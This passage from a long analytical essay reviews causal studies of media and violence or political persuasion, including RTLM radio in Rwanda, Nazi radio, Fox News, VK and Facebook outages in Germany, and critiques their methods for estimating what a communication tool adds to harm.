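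To get a national total, Yanagizawa-Drott used the regressions to predict how many people the courts would have prosecuted if no village had been able to receive RTLM. He repeated the calculation 500 times with slightly different coefficients, to reflect their uncertainty, and averaged the results.

| | Prosecuted | Predicted without RTLM | Difference | Share due to RTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence, direct effect only | 77,269 | 71,311 | 5,958 | 7.7% |
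| Militia violence, with spillovers | 77,269 | 54,841 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
| Individual violence | 432,557 | 404,240 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
| All violence, with spillovers | 509,826 | 459,111 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

About 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, would not have taken part without the station RTLM. A researcher who ignored spillovers would have attributed about 6,000 militia members to RTLM instead of 22,000. Ignoring spillovers can also make an estimate too high. If killers in one village had made people in neighbouring villages feel that they need not join in, reception in that village would have reduced violence in the others, and the direct effect alone would have overstated how much violence RTLM caused nationally.

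The 10% estimate is imprecise. The 459,111 has a standard deviation of 21,358, so a range of two standard deviations either way puts the effect at about 8,000 to 93,000 perpetrators, or 2% to 18% of the total. Yanagizawa-Drott also converted the estimate into about 50,000 deaths by assuming that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, an assumption he called speculative.

### Why 10% is not the uplift from radio

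The calculation compares the real Rwanda with one in which nobody could hear RTLM, which removes both the transmitters and everything the station broadcast. In the earlier notation, m stands for RTLM's calls to kill and t for radio. Villages with full reception had both, giving Y(1,1), and villages without reception had neither, giving Y(0,0), although they may have heard similar calls from officials and militias. The 10% comes from the difference between these two outcomes. The uplift from radio would be Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), where Y(1,0) is the outcome if the same extremists, without radio, had put their effort into the next-best way of spreading the same calls.

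Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that his calculation leaves out how political leaders would have responded to losing the station. Newspapers would have been a poor substitute, because many people in the countryside could not read, but officials and militia leaders were already recruiting face to face. If more face-to-face recruiting would have drawn in some of the 51,000, the uplift from radio is below 10%.

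The uplift from RTLM itself could be even smaller, because the extremists might have moved their broadcasts to Radio Rwanda if the United States had jammed RTLM, as the commander of the UN peacekeepers urged at the time. The government also owned Radio Rwanda, which had eight transmitters and covered 86% of the average village's area, compared with 18.5% for RTLM. But the extremists would have lost some credibility by moving, because listeners distrusted Radio Rwanda. Internal power struggles had also left that station largely inactive in the first weeks of the genocide.

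Radio Rwanda also provides a rough estimate of Y(0,1), radio without the calls to kill, since its anti-Tutsi content was much milder. Yanagizawa-Drott found no significant effect of its reception on violence. This is weak evidence for total violence, because the estimate is close to zero but its margin of error includes an effect nearly as large as RTLM's. The evidence is stronger for militia violence, where the top of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.27, compared with an estimate of 0.67 for RTLM in the same regression. Access to a radio signal therefore doesn't explain the militia violence, but the content of RTLM's broadcasts probably does.

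### Objections to the Rwandan estimate

#### Context and timing

The political scientist Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, disputes the view, found in popular accounts and many academic ones, that Rwanda is the textbook case of hate speech on the radio setting off a genocide. He interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, and most told him that radio was not the main reason they joined the attacks. They described a core of local leaders and "young toughs" who recruited other men house to house. Straus concluded that the broadcasts spurred on some hardliners but mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a blog post about an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, points out that comparing villages could not refute this claim, because every village was in the same context.

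The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate implies that about 90% of the perpetrators would have taken part without RTLM, and we would expect the large spillovers if radio influenced a few militia leaders who then recruited others. Straus's point about context is the interaction described earlier, since the civil war, the extremist government and the station may all have been necessary for the same killings.

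The court records give one total per village for the whole genocide, with no dates, so they do not show whether killings in a village began before the broadcasts. The regression therefore cannot distinguish a station that started the violence, as the popular account holds, from one that drew more people into violence already under way, because either would add perpetrators.

#### Reception and listening

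Danning, in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive the station, although any effect on violence would come from listening to it. Rwandans often listened in groups and gathered where the signal was good. Many also farmed on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. In *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, written for the American free-speech organisation FIRE, Danning mentions a militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to the radio, then came down and told people what he had heard. Nearly everyone in a village could therefore be part of the station's audience even if the signal covered only a fifth of the village's area.

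This objection describes the data fairly, but it mostly suggests that the estimate is too low. If group listening gave a village with 20% reception the same audience as a village with 100%, the two would show similar levels of violence even if the broadcasts were very effective, and β would shrink towards zero. The objection would undermine the finding only if differences in listening habits between villages were linked both to the hills and to some other cause of violence. The man on the roof is also part of the effect, since he had nothing to pass on without the station.

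For his second argument, Danning predicted violence in each area using all of the original variables, then again without reception. The predictions were almost equally good. He inferred that reception is unlikely to cause violence, but accepted that this doesn't prove the broadcasts had no effect.

The inference from Danning's test is too strong, because a real effect of the size Yanagizawa-Drott reports would barely improve the predictions. Differences between communes account for 72% of the variation in reception, which leaves a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points between villages in the same commune. With a β of about 0.5, a difference of that size changes the number of perpetrators by about 6%. The number varies far more for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 329 around an average of 389. The test does show that the whole estimate depends on little variation in reception.

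Poorly measured reception could create false spillovers, however. If a village's own reception is measured inaccurately, its neighbours' reception acts as a second measurement, and part of the direct effect will look like an effect of the neighbours. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated how large this error could be. An engineering study that compared the software's predictions with real signals implies that about 80% of the variation in predicted reception is genuine. In that case, the error would produce a false spillover coefficient of 0.16, compared with an actual coefficient of 2.04. Even if only 40% were genuine, the false coefficient would be 0.42, still below the 95% range for the actual one. The calculation covers errors in the software's predictions, not listening habits. If villagers walked to a neighbouring village to hear the radio, that would also appear as a spillover, which would change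 the explanation of the effect but not its size.

#### Prosecutions as a measure of violence

Prosecutions are only an indirect measure of killings, and the courts began work seven years after the genocide. Where RTLM led to more deaths, fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone, which would make its effect look too small. But radio might have encouraged survivors to come forward after the war, which would make the effect look too large. RTLM could not have done this, because it went off the air in July 1994. Radio Rwanda could have, since it became the main outlet of the new Tutsi-led government, but its reception predicted neither prosecutions nor RTLM's reception.

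Yanagizawa-Drott also checked the result against a source that didn't depend on courts. In 1999 and 2000, a survey of about 2,400 households in 332 villages asked women how many children they had borne and how many had died. More had died where RTLM's reception was better, but only in households that had lived in the same village during the genocide. The effect was mainly on sons, which fits the killers' targeting of males. The survey covers deaths from all causes and leaves out families in which nobody survived, so it cannot replace the court records as a measure, but its results make it unlikely that the pattern is an artifact of those records.

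#### Neighbouring villages are not independent

Nearby villages share soil, markets, officials and militias, most of which the regression does not measure. Their errors are therefore correlated, so 1,065 villages provide less information than 1,065 unrelated places would. Ignoring this makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Yanagizawa-Drott used standard errors that allow for correlation between any two villages less than 50 kilometres apart, and got similar results by raising the limit to 100 kilometres and by grouping villages by district.

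These are the right corrections, but they are less reliable when there are few independent areas, and Rwanda, at only about 200 kilometres across, contains few areas that are 50 kilometres apart. The estimated effect on total violence is also barely significant at the 5% level (0.484, with a standard error of 0.235), and the effect on individual violence is significant only at the 10% level.

#### A local effect

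Yanagizawa-Drott writes that only limited inferences can be drawn from one historical case, and the effect he found for the broadcasts varied within Rwanda. It was about half as strong where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was one standard deviation (six percentage points) higher, perhaps because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. It was also weaker where Tutsis made up more of the population, though only for individual violence. The broadcasts were backed by a government that was killing its opponents, and a propagandist without that power would probably not have an effect as large as 10%.

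The estimate may also be too low for Rwanda itself, because a comparison between villages misses any effect that all of them shared. FIRE recounts that RTLM's broadcasters sometimes told killers where to find victims and read out the licence plates of people fleeing. If a militia heard this and drove 30 kilometres to a village with no reception, the comparison would count the deaths there as unrelated to the station. The broadcasts may also have helped national leaders to coordinate, which would have affected every village.

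### The same radios with a different message

Within four years, German radio went from favouring the democratic government to favouring the Nazis. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses this change to study the effect of the message while the medium stayed the same. Until 1929, the stations carried concerts, lectures and weather reports but almost no politics. The democratic government then introduced political news slanted in its own favour and kept the Nazis off the air almost completely. Hitler gained control of the stations when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. In the five weeks before the March election, he spoke on the radio 16 times, and Nazi officials made 28 appearances in all, compared with four in the previous ten years.

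Adena and colleagues coded the slant of the broadcasts as 0 in 1928, −1 from 1929 to 1932 and +1 from 1933. They multiplied it by each district's exposure to radio, which they measured by signal strength or by the share of households that such a signal would lead to subscribe. The regression is

Nazi vote share = β × slant × exposure + district effect + election effect + controls

The district effect removes everything about a district that stayed the same, such as its religion or old loyalties, and the election effect removes national swings. Radio's effect on the Nazi vote changed sign when the broadcasts changed sides, which would not have happened if radio as a medium had always helped or always hurt the Nazis. In a district where predicted subscriptions were 8.2 percentage points higher, the Nazi vote rose by 1.8 points less between 1928 and 1930, and by about one point more between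 November 1932 and March 1933.

| Election | Content of broadcasts | Nazi vote | Estimated vote had the content not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | No politics | 2.6% | – |
| September 1930 | Favoured the government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | Favoured the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% |

By Adena and colleagues' own equation, the gain of 2.9 points in 1933 reflects the whole swing from hostile broadcasts to friendly ones, so their description of the last column as the vote without radio is not quite right for that year. Switching the radio off in January would also have ended the hostile broadcasts, and would have reduced the Nazi vote by about half as much.

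Much of Germany is flat, so hills alone do not create enough variation in reception, and the estimates also rely on distance from transmitters. Because the transmitters stood in or near big cities, the German estimates depend more than the Rwandan ones on controls for population and distance to the nearest city. Two checks support the German estimates. Signal strength had no effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when broadcasts were apolitical. The reversal also appears whichever year's signal strength the researchers use, so the construction of new transmitters doesn't explain it.

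The 1933 estimate is weaker because much else changed early that year. The Nazis arrested Communist leaders, attacked Social Democratic meetings and suspended most civil liberties. The election effect removes the national impact of this terror, but if the terror was worse in districts with good reception, some of its effect would look like an effect of radio. The 1930 estimate, which is also larger, does not have this problem. Assuming four voters per subscription, the corresponding persuasion rates were 36.8% in 1930 and 9.8% in 1933. Adena and colleagues suggest that the later campaign did worse because it was shorter and aimed at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. It is also easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it.

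In the four-worlds notation, the study estimates the effect of changing m while t stays at 1, which is still not uplift. But the years before 1933 give some idea of what the Nazis could do with their next-best means. Between 1928 and July 1932, they went from 2.6% to 37.3% of the vote with rallies, posters and newspapers, while radio broadcasts were mostly against them. So they would probably have won back some of the 2.9 points by other methods.

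#### When propaganda backfires

Adena and colleagues also studied harm under the dictatorship. Before 1942, the deportation of Jews depended largely on denunciations by neighbours, so the number deported from a city partly reflects how its residents behaved. A signal one standard deviation stronger raised deportations by 21%, from an average of 11.7 people per city, and raised antisemitic letters from residents to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* by 22%.

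These averages combine opposite effects. In German cities that had pogroms during the Black Death of 1348–1350, which the researchers treat as a sign of long-standing antisemitism, the effect of radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities that had a Jewish community but no pogrom, a stronger signal reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. The researchers suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false came to think worse of the regime, and may have become more willing to hide Jews. This part of the study compares cities at one point in time and can't use a change in broadcast content, so it needs stronger assumptions than the election results. If it is right, delivering a message more effectively can reduce harm where the audience rejects it, so uplift can be negative.

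### An extra channel in Russia

Russia's 1999 parliamentary election also allowed a comparison in which the medium was much the same everywhere. About three-quarters of the population could receive the only national television channel independent of the government, and the rest could still watch the other national channels. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, found that access to the independent channel cut the vote for the government's party by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points, and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

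Television was available with or without the channel, so these figures mainly reflect what the channel broadcast. They are much larger than the German estimate for 1933. One likely reason is that the independent channel gave viewers political news that no other national channel offered, whereas German voters could also get the Nazi message from posters, newspapers and rallies. The fall in turnout fits the point about persuasion in Germany, since some government supporters may have stayed at home instead of switching sides. The Russian study did not measure harm, because honest criticism is not deception, even when it loses a government votes.

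### Serbian radio in Croatia

About 20,000 people died in the war between Serbs and Croats from 1991 to 1995. More than a decade later, Serbian public radio still carried nationalist programmes, and its signal reached some Croatian villages across the border but not others. Croats could understand the broadcasts because the two languages are about as close as British and American English. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011) studied how the broadcasts affected the Croats who heard them.

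The researchers drove to 139 villages near the border with an ordinary portable radio and checked in the centre of each whether they could pick up a Serbian public station. They also used the Irregular Terrain Model to predict the signal in all 417 villages within 75 kilometres of the border. The reception they measured was almost unrelated to the villages' social characteristics. Predicted signal strength was related to them, so the estimate based on it depends more on controls.

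The study of Serbian radio among Croats could also check whether reception led to listening, which Danning found was missing from the evidence on Rwanda. In a street survey of 70 people in nine villages, 26% of respondents in villages with reception said they never listened to Serbian radio, against 62% in villages without it. Reception made a clear difference, but 38% of respondents in villages supposedly without a signal still listened sometimes, perhaps in their cars or on better receivers. The sample is very small, but it suggests that comparing villages by reception understates the effect of listening. Many Croats seem to have tuned in for the music and heard the political content as well.

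In the 2007 election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties won more votes in villages that could receive Serbian radio. The persuasion rate was 3% to 4%, low for a study of this kind. The 2011 election gave similar results, but evidence of an effect in 2003, for which the data are worse, was limited. The researchers also looked for graffiti such as "Kill a Serb" on public buildings and found offensive examples in 36 of the 139 villages, more often where people could hear Serbian radio. Hungarian radio also crossed the border, but few Croats understand it, and it had no effect on the nationalist vote. This makes it unlikely that villages with good reception were already more nationalist.

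DellaVigna and colleagues then ran a laboratory experiment that held the medium constant and varied the content. They randomly divided students in Vukovar, a Croatian city that Serbs had occupied during the war, into three groups. Each group heard three news items separated by two songs. The first two items came from Croatian radio and were the same for everyone. The songs and the third item were typical of Croatian radio for one group, of an independent Serbian station for another, and of Serbian public radio for the last. The last group heard a song about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes. None of the news items mentioned the war. Afterwards, the students who had heard Serbian public radio expressed the most hostility to Serbs. The independent Serbian station had a smaller effect, so a reminder of the former enemy does not account for the whole difference. The students'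 answers are an intermediate outcome, recorded straight after the broadcast, but they support the explanation that nationalist content caused the difference in votes and graffiti.

The Serbian case also comes closest to measuring the uplift from a medium. The stations were broadcasting to Serbs in Serbia, and according to DellaVigna and colleagues, they would have put their transmitters nearer the border if they had wanted a Croatian audience. Since they were not trying to reach Croats, they would not have looked for another way to do so if the signal had stopped at the border. There was therefore no next-best means, so Y(1,0) equals Y(0,0) and the whole effect on Croatian votes and graffiti is uplift from radio. In Rwanda and Germany, the propagandists wanted to reach their audience and would have tried other means without radio.

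## Evidence from staggered rollouts and outages

Rollout studies use the fact that a technology reached some places or groups earlier than others, so researchers can follow the same place before and after it had access. Outage studies examine what happens when people lose a technology they already use. Rollout studies share a weakness with the radio studies, because a new medium usually brings new messages with it. An outage, however, can interrupt a tool while the messages continue elsewhere. A study of Facebook outages in Germany is therefore the closest model for estimating what generative AI adds, although its results are less certain than they first appear.

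### How arrival dates identify an effect

Suppose a social network opens in region A in the second year and in region B in the third. The invented figures below are hate crimes per 100,000 people. Without the network, both regions would have had 10 every year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (network from year 2) | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Region B (network from year 3) | 10 | 10 | 12 |

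In year 2, region B shows what would have happened in A without the network, if the two regions would otherwise have followed parallel trends. The difference-in-differences is 2, which is correct. Researchers often plot such results as an event study, which lines up places by time since the technology arrived instead of by calendar year. The gap between places with and without the technology should stay flat before arrival and change afterwards.

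When there are many regions and dates, economists have usually run a single regression, known as two-way fixed effects:

harm = β × access + region effect + year effect + error

This regression gives a β of exactly zero for the table above. Yet the network added 2 crimes in A in year 2, 6 in A in year 3, and 2 in B in year 3, an average of 3.3.

Andrew Goodman-Bacon explained the problem in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (2021). The regression's estimate is a weighted average of all possible two-group comparisons in the data. This example has two, weighted equally. The first compares A with B between years 1 and 2 and gives +2. The second compares B with A between years 2 and 3. Crime rose by 2 in B but by 4 in A, where the network's effect was still growing, so this comparison gives −2. If the effect in A had stayed at 2, both comparisons would have been right.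 The regression's estimate is wrong when effects change with time since adoption, which is likely if people need time to learn a technology or to find each other on it.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed a remedy in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2021). They estimate a separate effect for each group of adopters in each year, and compare adopters only with places that don't have the technology yet. If a region C had never got the network and had stayed at 10, their method would recover all three effects. Without region C, it would recover only the first, because every region has the network after year 2. No statistical method can make up for the missing comparison group when a technology reaches everyone within a few months.

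### Fox News on local cable

Fox News, a conservative 24-hour news channel, launched in October 1996. Local cable companies decided separately whether to carry it, and often had to drop another channel to make room. Whether a town had the channel by 2000 depended largely on when its cable company reached a deal with Fox. By that November, AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, offered it in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, offered it in 7.5%. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns in 28 states. About a fifth of the towns had Fox News by the 2000 election. The study used only two dates, the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, so the problem with early adopters doesn't arise.

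The result depends heavily on what the regression controls for.

| Controls | Estimated effect on the Republican vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.25 |
| Demographics | +0.27 |
| Demographics and size of the cable system | +0.80 |
| The same, within congressional districts | +0.42 |
| The same, within counties | +0.69 |

The first two estimates are indistinguishable from zero. DellaVigna and Kaplan prefer the last two because Fox News went first to large cable systems and to certain areas, and voting trends differed between areas. Once they controlled for the cable system, the 1996 vote did not predict which towns within a district or county got Fox News.

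They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there cannot be one. Whether a town had Fox News in 2000 was not significantly related to how its vote changed between 1988 and 1992, before the channel existed. But that estimate is 0.26 points with a standard error of 0.26, so it does not rule out a difference as large as the channel's estimated effect. In a more reassuring test, towns that got the channel between 2000 and 2003 did not move towards the Republicans between 1996 and 2000, with a margin of error of only about a quarter of a point.

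An earlier draft found no effect. It gave small towns the same weight as large ones, included 546 towns with doubtful cable or voting data, and covered four fewer states. The published version's choices are easier to defend, but an effect of half a percentage point is near the limit of what a study can detect with this kind of data.

A small effect can still decide a close election. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News moved about 200,000 votes nationally in the 2000 presidential election. Florida was not among the 28 states they studied, but if the effect there was the same as elsewhere, Fox News moved about 10,800 votes in the state. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

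In the within-district comparison, cable access to the channel increased the share of residents who watched it for at least half an hour a week by 3.7 percentage points. Dividing 0.42 by 3.7 gives a persuasion rate of about 11%, and adjusting for turnout and existing Republican voters barely changes it. The within-county comparison gives 28%. If everyone who remembers watching in the past week counts as exposed, the two rates fall to 3% and 8%. Estimates from the same votes therefore differ by up to a factor of nine, depending on the comparison and on what counts as watching.

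None of these figures measures the uplift from a tool. DellaVigna and Kaplan left out towns whose cable system did not carry CNN, so every town in the sample already had 24-hour television news, and Fox News brought new content to an existing medium. A vote for a legal party is also not political harm unless deception caused it. The more useful result here is that the effect was smaller where there was more competition. Each additional ten channels on the local cable system reduced it by 0.19 points in the within-district comparison, as Simon and Altay's argument about scarce attention would predict.

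### Mobile internet and trust in government

Third-generation (3G) mobile networks were the first to make the internet practical on a phone, and they spread unevenly both within and between countries. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) linked the expansion of 3G to Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They used network coverage maps to calculate the population's average access in each region and year (FREE Policy Briefs, *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet*, 2021). They examined whether opinion changed more where coverage grew more.

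On average, approval of governments fell as 3G arrived. It fell only where the state did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the state censored traditional media. Where a corruption scandal broke, people with 3G became more likely to see their government as corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, Guriev and colleagues found that 3G made people think better of the government. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them, but other opposition parties did not.

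Regions got 3G at different dates, and its effects may have grown as more people bought smartphones, so a two-way fixed-effects regression could give wrong estimates here, as described above. Guriev and colleagues also used data on lightning strikes, which damage network equipment and slow the spread of coverage for reasons that have little to do with politics. This check relies less on when companies chose to build.

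The result on censorship resembles the interaction between message and tool. Adding 3G changes little where the state blocks critical messages and m is close to 0, but it has an effect where such messages circulate freely. This evidence is only suggestive, because countries that censor the internet differ from others in many ways, and their residents may be afraid to tell a pollster that they disapprove of the government.

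Lower approval is not harm either, and people benefit from learning that an official is corrupt. Guriev, Melnikov and colleagues (2025) reported in *Mobile Broadband Accountability, Populism, and Misinformation* that mobile internet had made governments more accountable but had also widened partisan divides and increased the consumption of misinformation. An estimate of 3G's effect on politics averages over true reports, lies and everything else on the internet, so it cannot show how much 3G added to any particular kind of campaign.

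### VK and hate crime in Russia

Pavel Durov was a student at Saint Petersburg State University when he launched VKontakte (VK), a social network much like Facebook, in October 2006. At first people could join only by invitation through a student forum, so most early users were Durov's fellow students, who then drew in friends and relatives at home. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university around that time ended up with more VK users, and the difference lasted for years.

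In *Social Media and Xenophobia*, Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) used the number of such students as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in VK use that should have no other connection with hate crime. A city that sent many students to Saint Petersburg might be unusual in other ways, so they controlled for how many it had sent a few years earlier and later.

Their hate crime data cover 625 cities from 2007 to 2015 and come from SOVA, an independent Russian organisation. They measured existing nationalism by the 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party, because that election predated VK. In the 2024 revision, 10% more VK users increased hate crime by 21.7% in the cities where Rodina had done best and had an effect close to zero where it had done worst. Across all cities they found no consistent effect, although the margins of error are wide enough to include a large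 one. The pattern did not appear from 2004 to 2006, before VK could have caused it, but the records for those years are incomplete.

VK seems to have increased ethnic hate crime partly by helping people find accomplices, since the effect was strongest for crimes with several perpetrators. Ethnic hate crimes by lone attackers also increased in nationalist cities, so coordination cannot be the whole explanation, and Bursztyn and colleagues looked for evidence of persuasion as well.

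Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities in 2018. People may not admit to prejudice, so half of the respondents saw four harmless statements and the other half saw the same four plus one about disliking some ethnicities. Respondents gave only the number of statements they agreed with. The researchers inferred from the difference between the two averages that 38% agreed with the hostile statement, compared with 33% who admitted it when asked directly. They estimated that a 10% increase in VK users raised the share inferred from the lists by 9.5 percentage points.

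That estimate is too large to take literally. By the same equation, doubling the number of VK users would add about 66 percentage points to a base of 38%, which is impossible. The instrument is also weaker than statisticians recommend, which can exaggerate estimates. The 21.7% comes from the same instrument and deserves similar caution. The contrast between nationalist and other cities is more believable than either number.

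VK is closer to a case of uplift than Fox News is. Xenophobes in cities with fewer VK users could still meet in person, use other websites or join a different social network, and they had nine years to do so. The comparison between cities therefore accounts for their next-best means. However, VK users wrote the messages themselves rather than spreading a single campaign's fixed message, and some of the hostile material might not have existed without the network.

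### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Around a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Between January 2015 and February 2017, two German organisations recorded 3,335 anti-refugee incidents, mostly damage to refugee homes, but also 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied whether Facebook helped turn hostility into attacks. They claim only that Facebook spread the hostility, not that it created it.

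To measure the message, they counted how many posts each week on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) contained the German word for refugee. The number ranged from 2 to 259. To measure use of the tool, they counted how many people in each of 4,466 municipalities had been active on that page, relative to population. They then looked at what happened when access failed. There were eight major Facebook outages across Germany, and 313 cases in which a municipality had a severe internet outage in a particular week. Leaving out the lower-order terms, the regression is

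attacks per refugee = β × users × posts + λ × outage × users × posts + municipality effect + week effect + error

The municipality and week effects work like the district and election effects in the study of German radio. A positive β means that in weeks with many hostile posts, attacks increase more in municipalities where more people use the page. If that link runs entirely through Facebook and an outage blocks all access, λ should equal −β.

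The estimate of β was 0.369. Müller and Schwarz illustrate it by comparing two cities whose AfD page use differs by one standard deviation. In a week with about 123 more posts about refugees than another week, the city with more users would have additional attacks equal to 35% of the average rate. λ was −0.327 during the national Facebook outages, which removes most of the link, and −2.037 during local internet outages.

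#### How the design corresponds to uplift

Each part of the design has a counterpart in the four worlds.

| Quantity | What represents it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message, m | Posts about refugees on the AfD page that week | News and attacks can also cause posts |
| Tool, t | Local Facebook use, and whether there is an outage | Internet outages block more than Facebook |
| Y(1,1) | Attacks in hostile weeks with normal access | Few attacks in any one municipality |
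| Y(1,0) | Attacks in equally hostile weeks during an outage | Nobody has had time to find a substitute |

The difference between the last two rows is Y(1,1) − Y(1,0), which the radio studies could rarely estimate. λ differs slightly because it shows whether losing the tool matters more when the message is strong and the local audience is large. It therefore corresponds to the interaction term, the part of the harm that needs both factors.

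#### Do the assumptions hold?

Outages can show Facebook's effect on attacks only if they don't coincide with some other cause of fewer attacks. Local outages were unrelated to how many people used the AfD page or to how many attacks a municipality had overall, and many came from technical faults at a single provider. Outages must also reduce attacks only by blocking Facebook, but a broken internet connection cuts off news sites and messaging too, and may keep people at home waiting for an engineer. Müller and Schwarz found that the effect of outages did not differ significantly where more households had broadband, which counts somewhat against these explanations. The national outages are better evidence on this point because only Facebook failed.

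People with mobile data could still log on during internet outages, which complicates the comparison. But Müller and Schwarz found fewer local posts and comments on the AfD page during outages, so phones did not fully replace home connections. Under-reporting is a less serious worry because more than half of the incidents came from police or parliamentary records, and the result was similar when only those incidents were counted.

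The message must also continue during the outage. One town's broken connection hardly changes the national number of posts, but when Facebook itself fails, people can't post, so the message weakens too. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2020), a later version of the paper, reports that right-wing social media posts had narrower and more loaded content than news reports. People who lost Facebook still heard about refugees, but in milder terms, so an outage also removed part of the message.

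#### Too few attacks

The data contain 3,335 incidents in 495,726 municipality-weeks, or about one for every 149, so one would expect only about two in the 313 municipality-weeks with a local outage. Even a count of zero would occur by chance about one time in eight if outages had no effect. Yet Müller and Schwarz report that outages reduced attacks by 70%, with a small standard error. Standard errors of this kind can be far too small when few observations have an outage and nearly all of them have zero attacks.

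The size of λ is another reason for caution. Cutting off Facebook completely should remove the link between posts and attacks, which requires a λ of −0.369, but the estimate for local outages is more than five times as large. Noise is a more likely explanation than the one Müller and Schwarz suggest, that outages cut people off altogether, because losing all access cannot remove more than the whole effect of having it.

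They tested for chance more directly by assigning 313 imaginary outages at random, 500 times. The real outages gave a stronger result than 97% of the imaginary sets, which is better evidence than the standard errors. But random assignment scatters the imaginary outages evenly, whereas a fault at one provider can affect neighbouring places for weeks. The real outages therefore provide less independent information than the same number of randomly assigned ones.

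Low counts are less of a problem for the national outages, because Germany averaged about 30 incidents a week, but there were only eight outages. Attacks were about 40% lower in those weeks, a surprisingly large drop given that Facebook usually fixes server faults within hours. In the corresponding test with randomly chosen weeks, the real drop was larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

#### Postponement and adaptation

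The outages may only have delayed some of the missing attacks on refugee homes. In their study of VK, Bursztyn and colleagues object that the German result could reflect attacks moving to days with more xenophobic content. Counting attacks in the weeks after each outage would help to show whether this happened.

An outage also comes as a surprise, so people have little time to adapt. If Facebook disappeared permanently, the AfD and its supporters would move to other platforms, email lists or meetings, and some of the attacks would return. Uplift is defined against the next-best means, so a short outage tends to overstate it. Outages also miss some of the uplift, because they don't undo months of earlier persuasion or break up friendships that began online. VK spread slowly enough for people to adapt and for effects to accumulate, which is one reason to want evidence from rollouts as well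 as outages.

#### The argument over Nutella

The first version of the German study drew wide attention in August 2018, and much of the criticism concerned its measure of Facebook use. No official data existed for individual municipalities, so Müller and Schwarz counted people who were active on Nutella's German Facebook page, one of the most popular in the country. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) joked that the results might equally show that eating Nutella leads to violence. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that there would "never be a perfect Facebook usage measure" and that the page was a valid substitute because it had no connection with far-right activity.

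Schwarz has the stronger argument. A rough measure of Facebook use would normally make an effect harder to find. The AfD measure in the 2019 draft could instead overstate the effect, since it may partly identify places with many far-right activists, who would react to the refugee debate even without Facebook. The two measures have different faults but gave similar results, which makes it less likely that either fault explains the findings.

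A better criticism concerned the *New York Times*'s report that attacks increased by about 50% wherever Facebook use was one standard deviation above average. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) pointed out that this figure describes differences between municipalities, not how much violence Facebook causes overall. Müller and Schwarz had also given the newspaper a figure for the overall effect, one-tenth of all anti-refugee violence.

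The estimate that Facebook accounted for a tenth of attacks is the closest to a national uplift, but it fits poorly with the later outage results. If it were right, switching Facebook off should reduce attacks by about 10%, not by 40% or 70%. The estimate may miss some of Facebook's effect, because the week effect absorbs anything that raised attacks equally everywhere. Even so, the gap is another reason to rely on the outages only for the direction of the effect, not its size.

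### Changing the message while the medium stays the same

In early 2020, two Fox News hosts with consecutive evening programmes and similar audiences provided a natural experiment. Tucker Carlson began warning viewers about the coronavirus in early February, while Sean Hannity played it down for several more weeks before changing course in March. *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Aakaash Rao, Christopher Roth and David Yanagizawa-Drott, compared places where Hannity was relatively more popular with places where Carlson was.

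Viewers choose their programmes, so the study also used variation in exposure that depended less on taste. People in different places tend to turn on the television at different times, so some Fox News viewers see more of one programme because it is on when they sit down. Places with more exposure to Hannity had more coronavirus cases and deaths in the early weeks of the pandemic.

As in the study of German radio, the medium was the same throughout, so the comparison estimates Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), not uplift. Likewise, a study comparing a deceptive chatbot with an honest one could show that the content was dangerous, but not that AI added to the danger.

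The German data include similar changes in the message while Facebook was working normally. Müller and Schwarz found a weaker link between posts about refugees and attacks on them in weeks when the Brexit referendum, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship dominated the news. AfD posts about other topics, including the European Union and Islam, did not significantly predict attacks on refugees.

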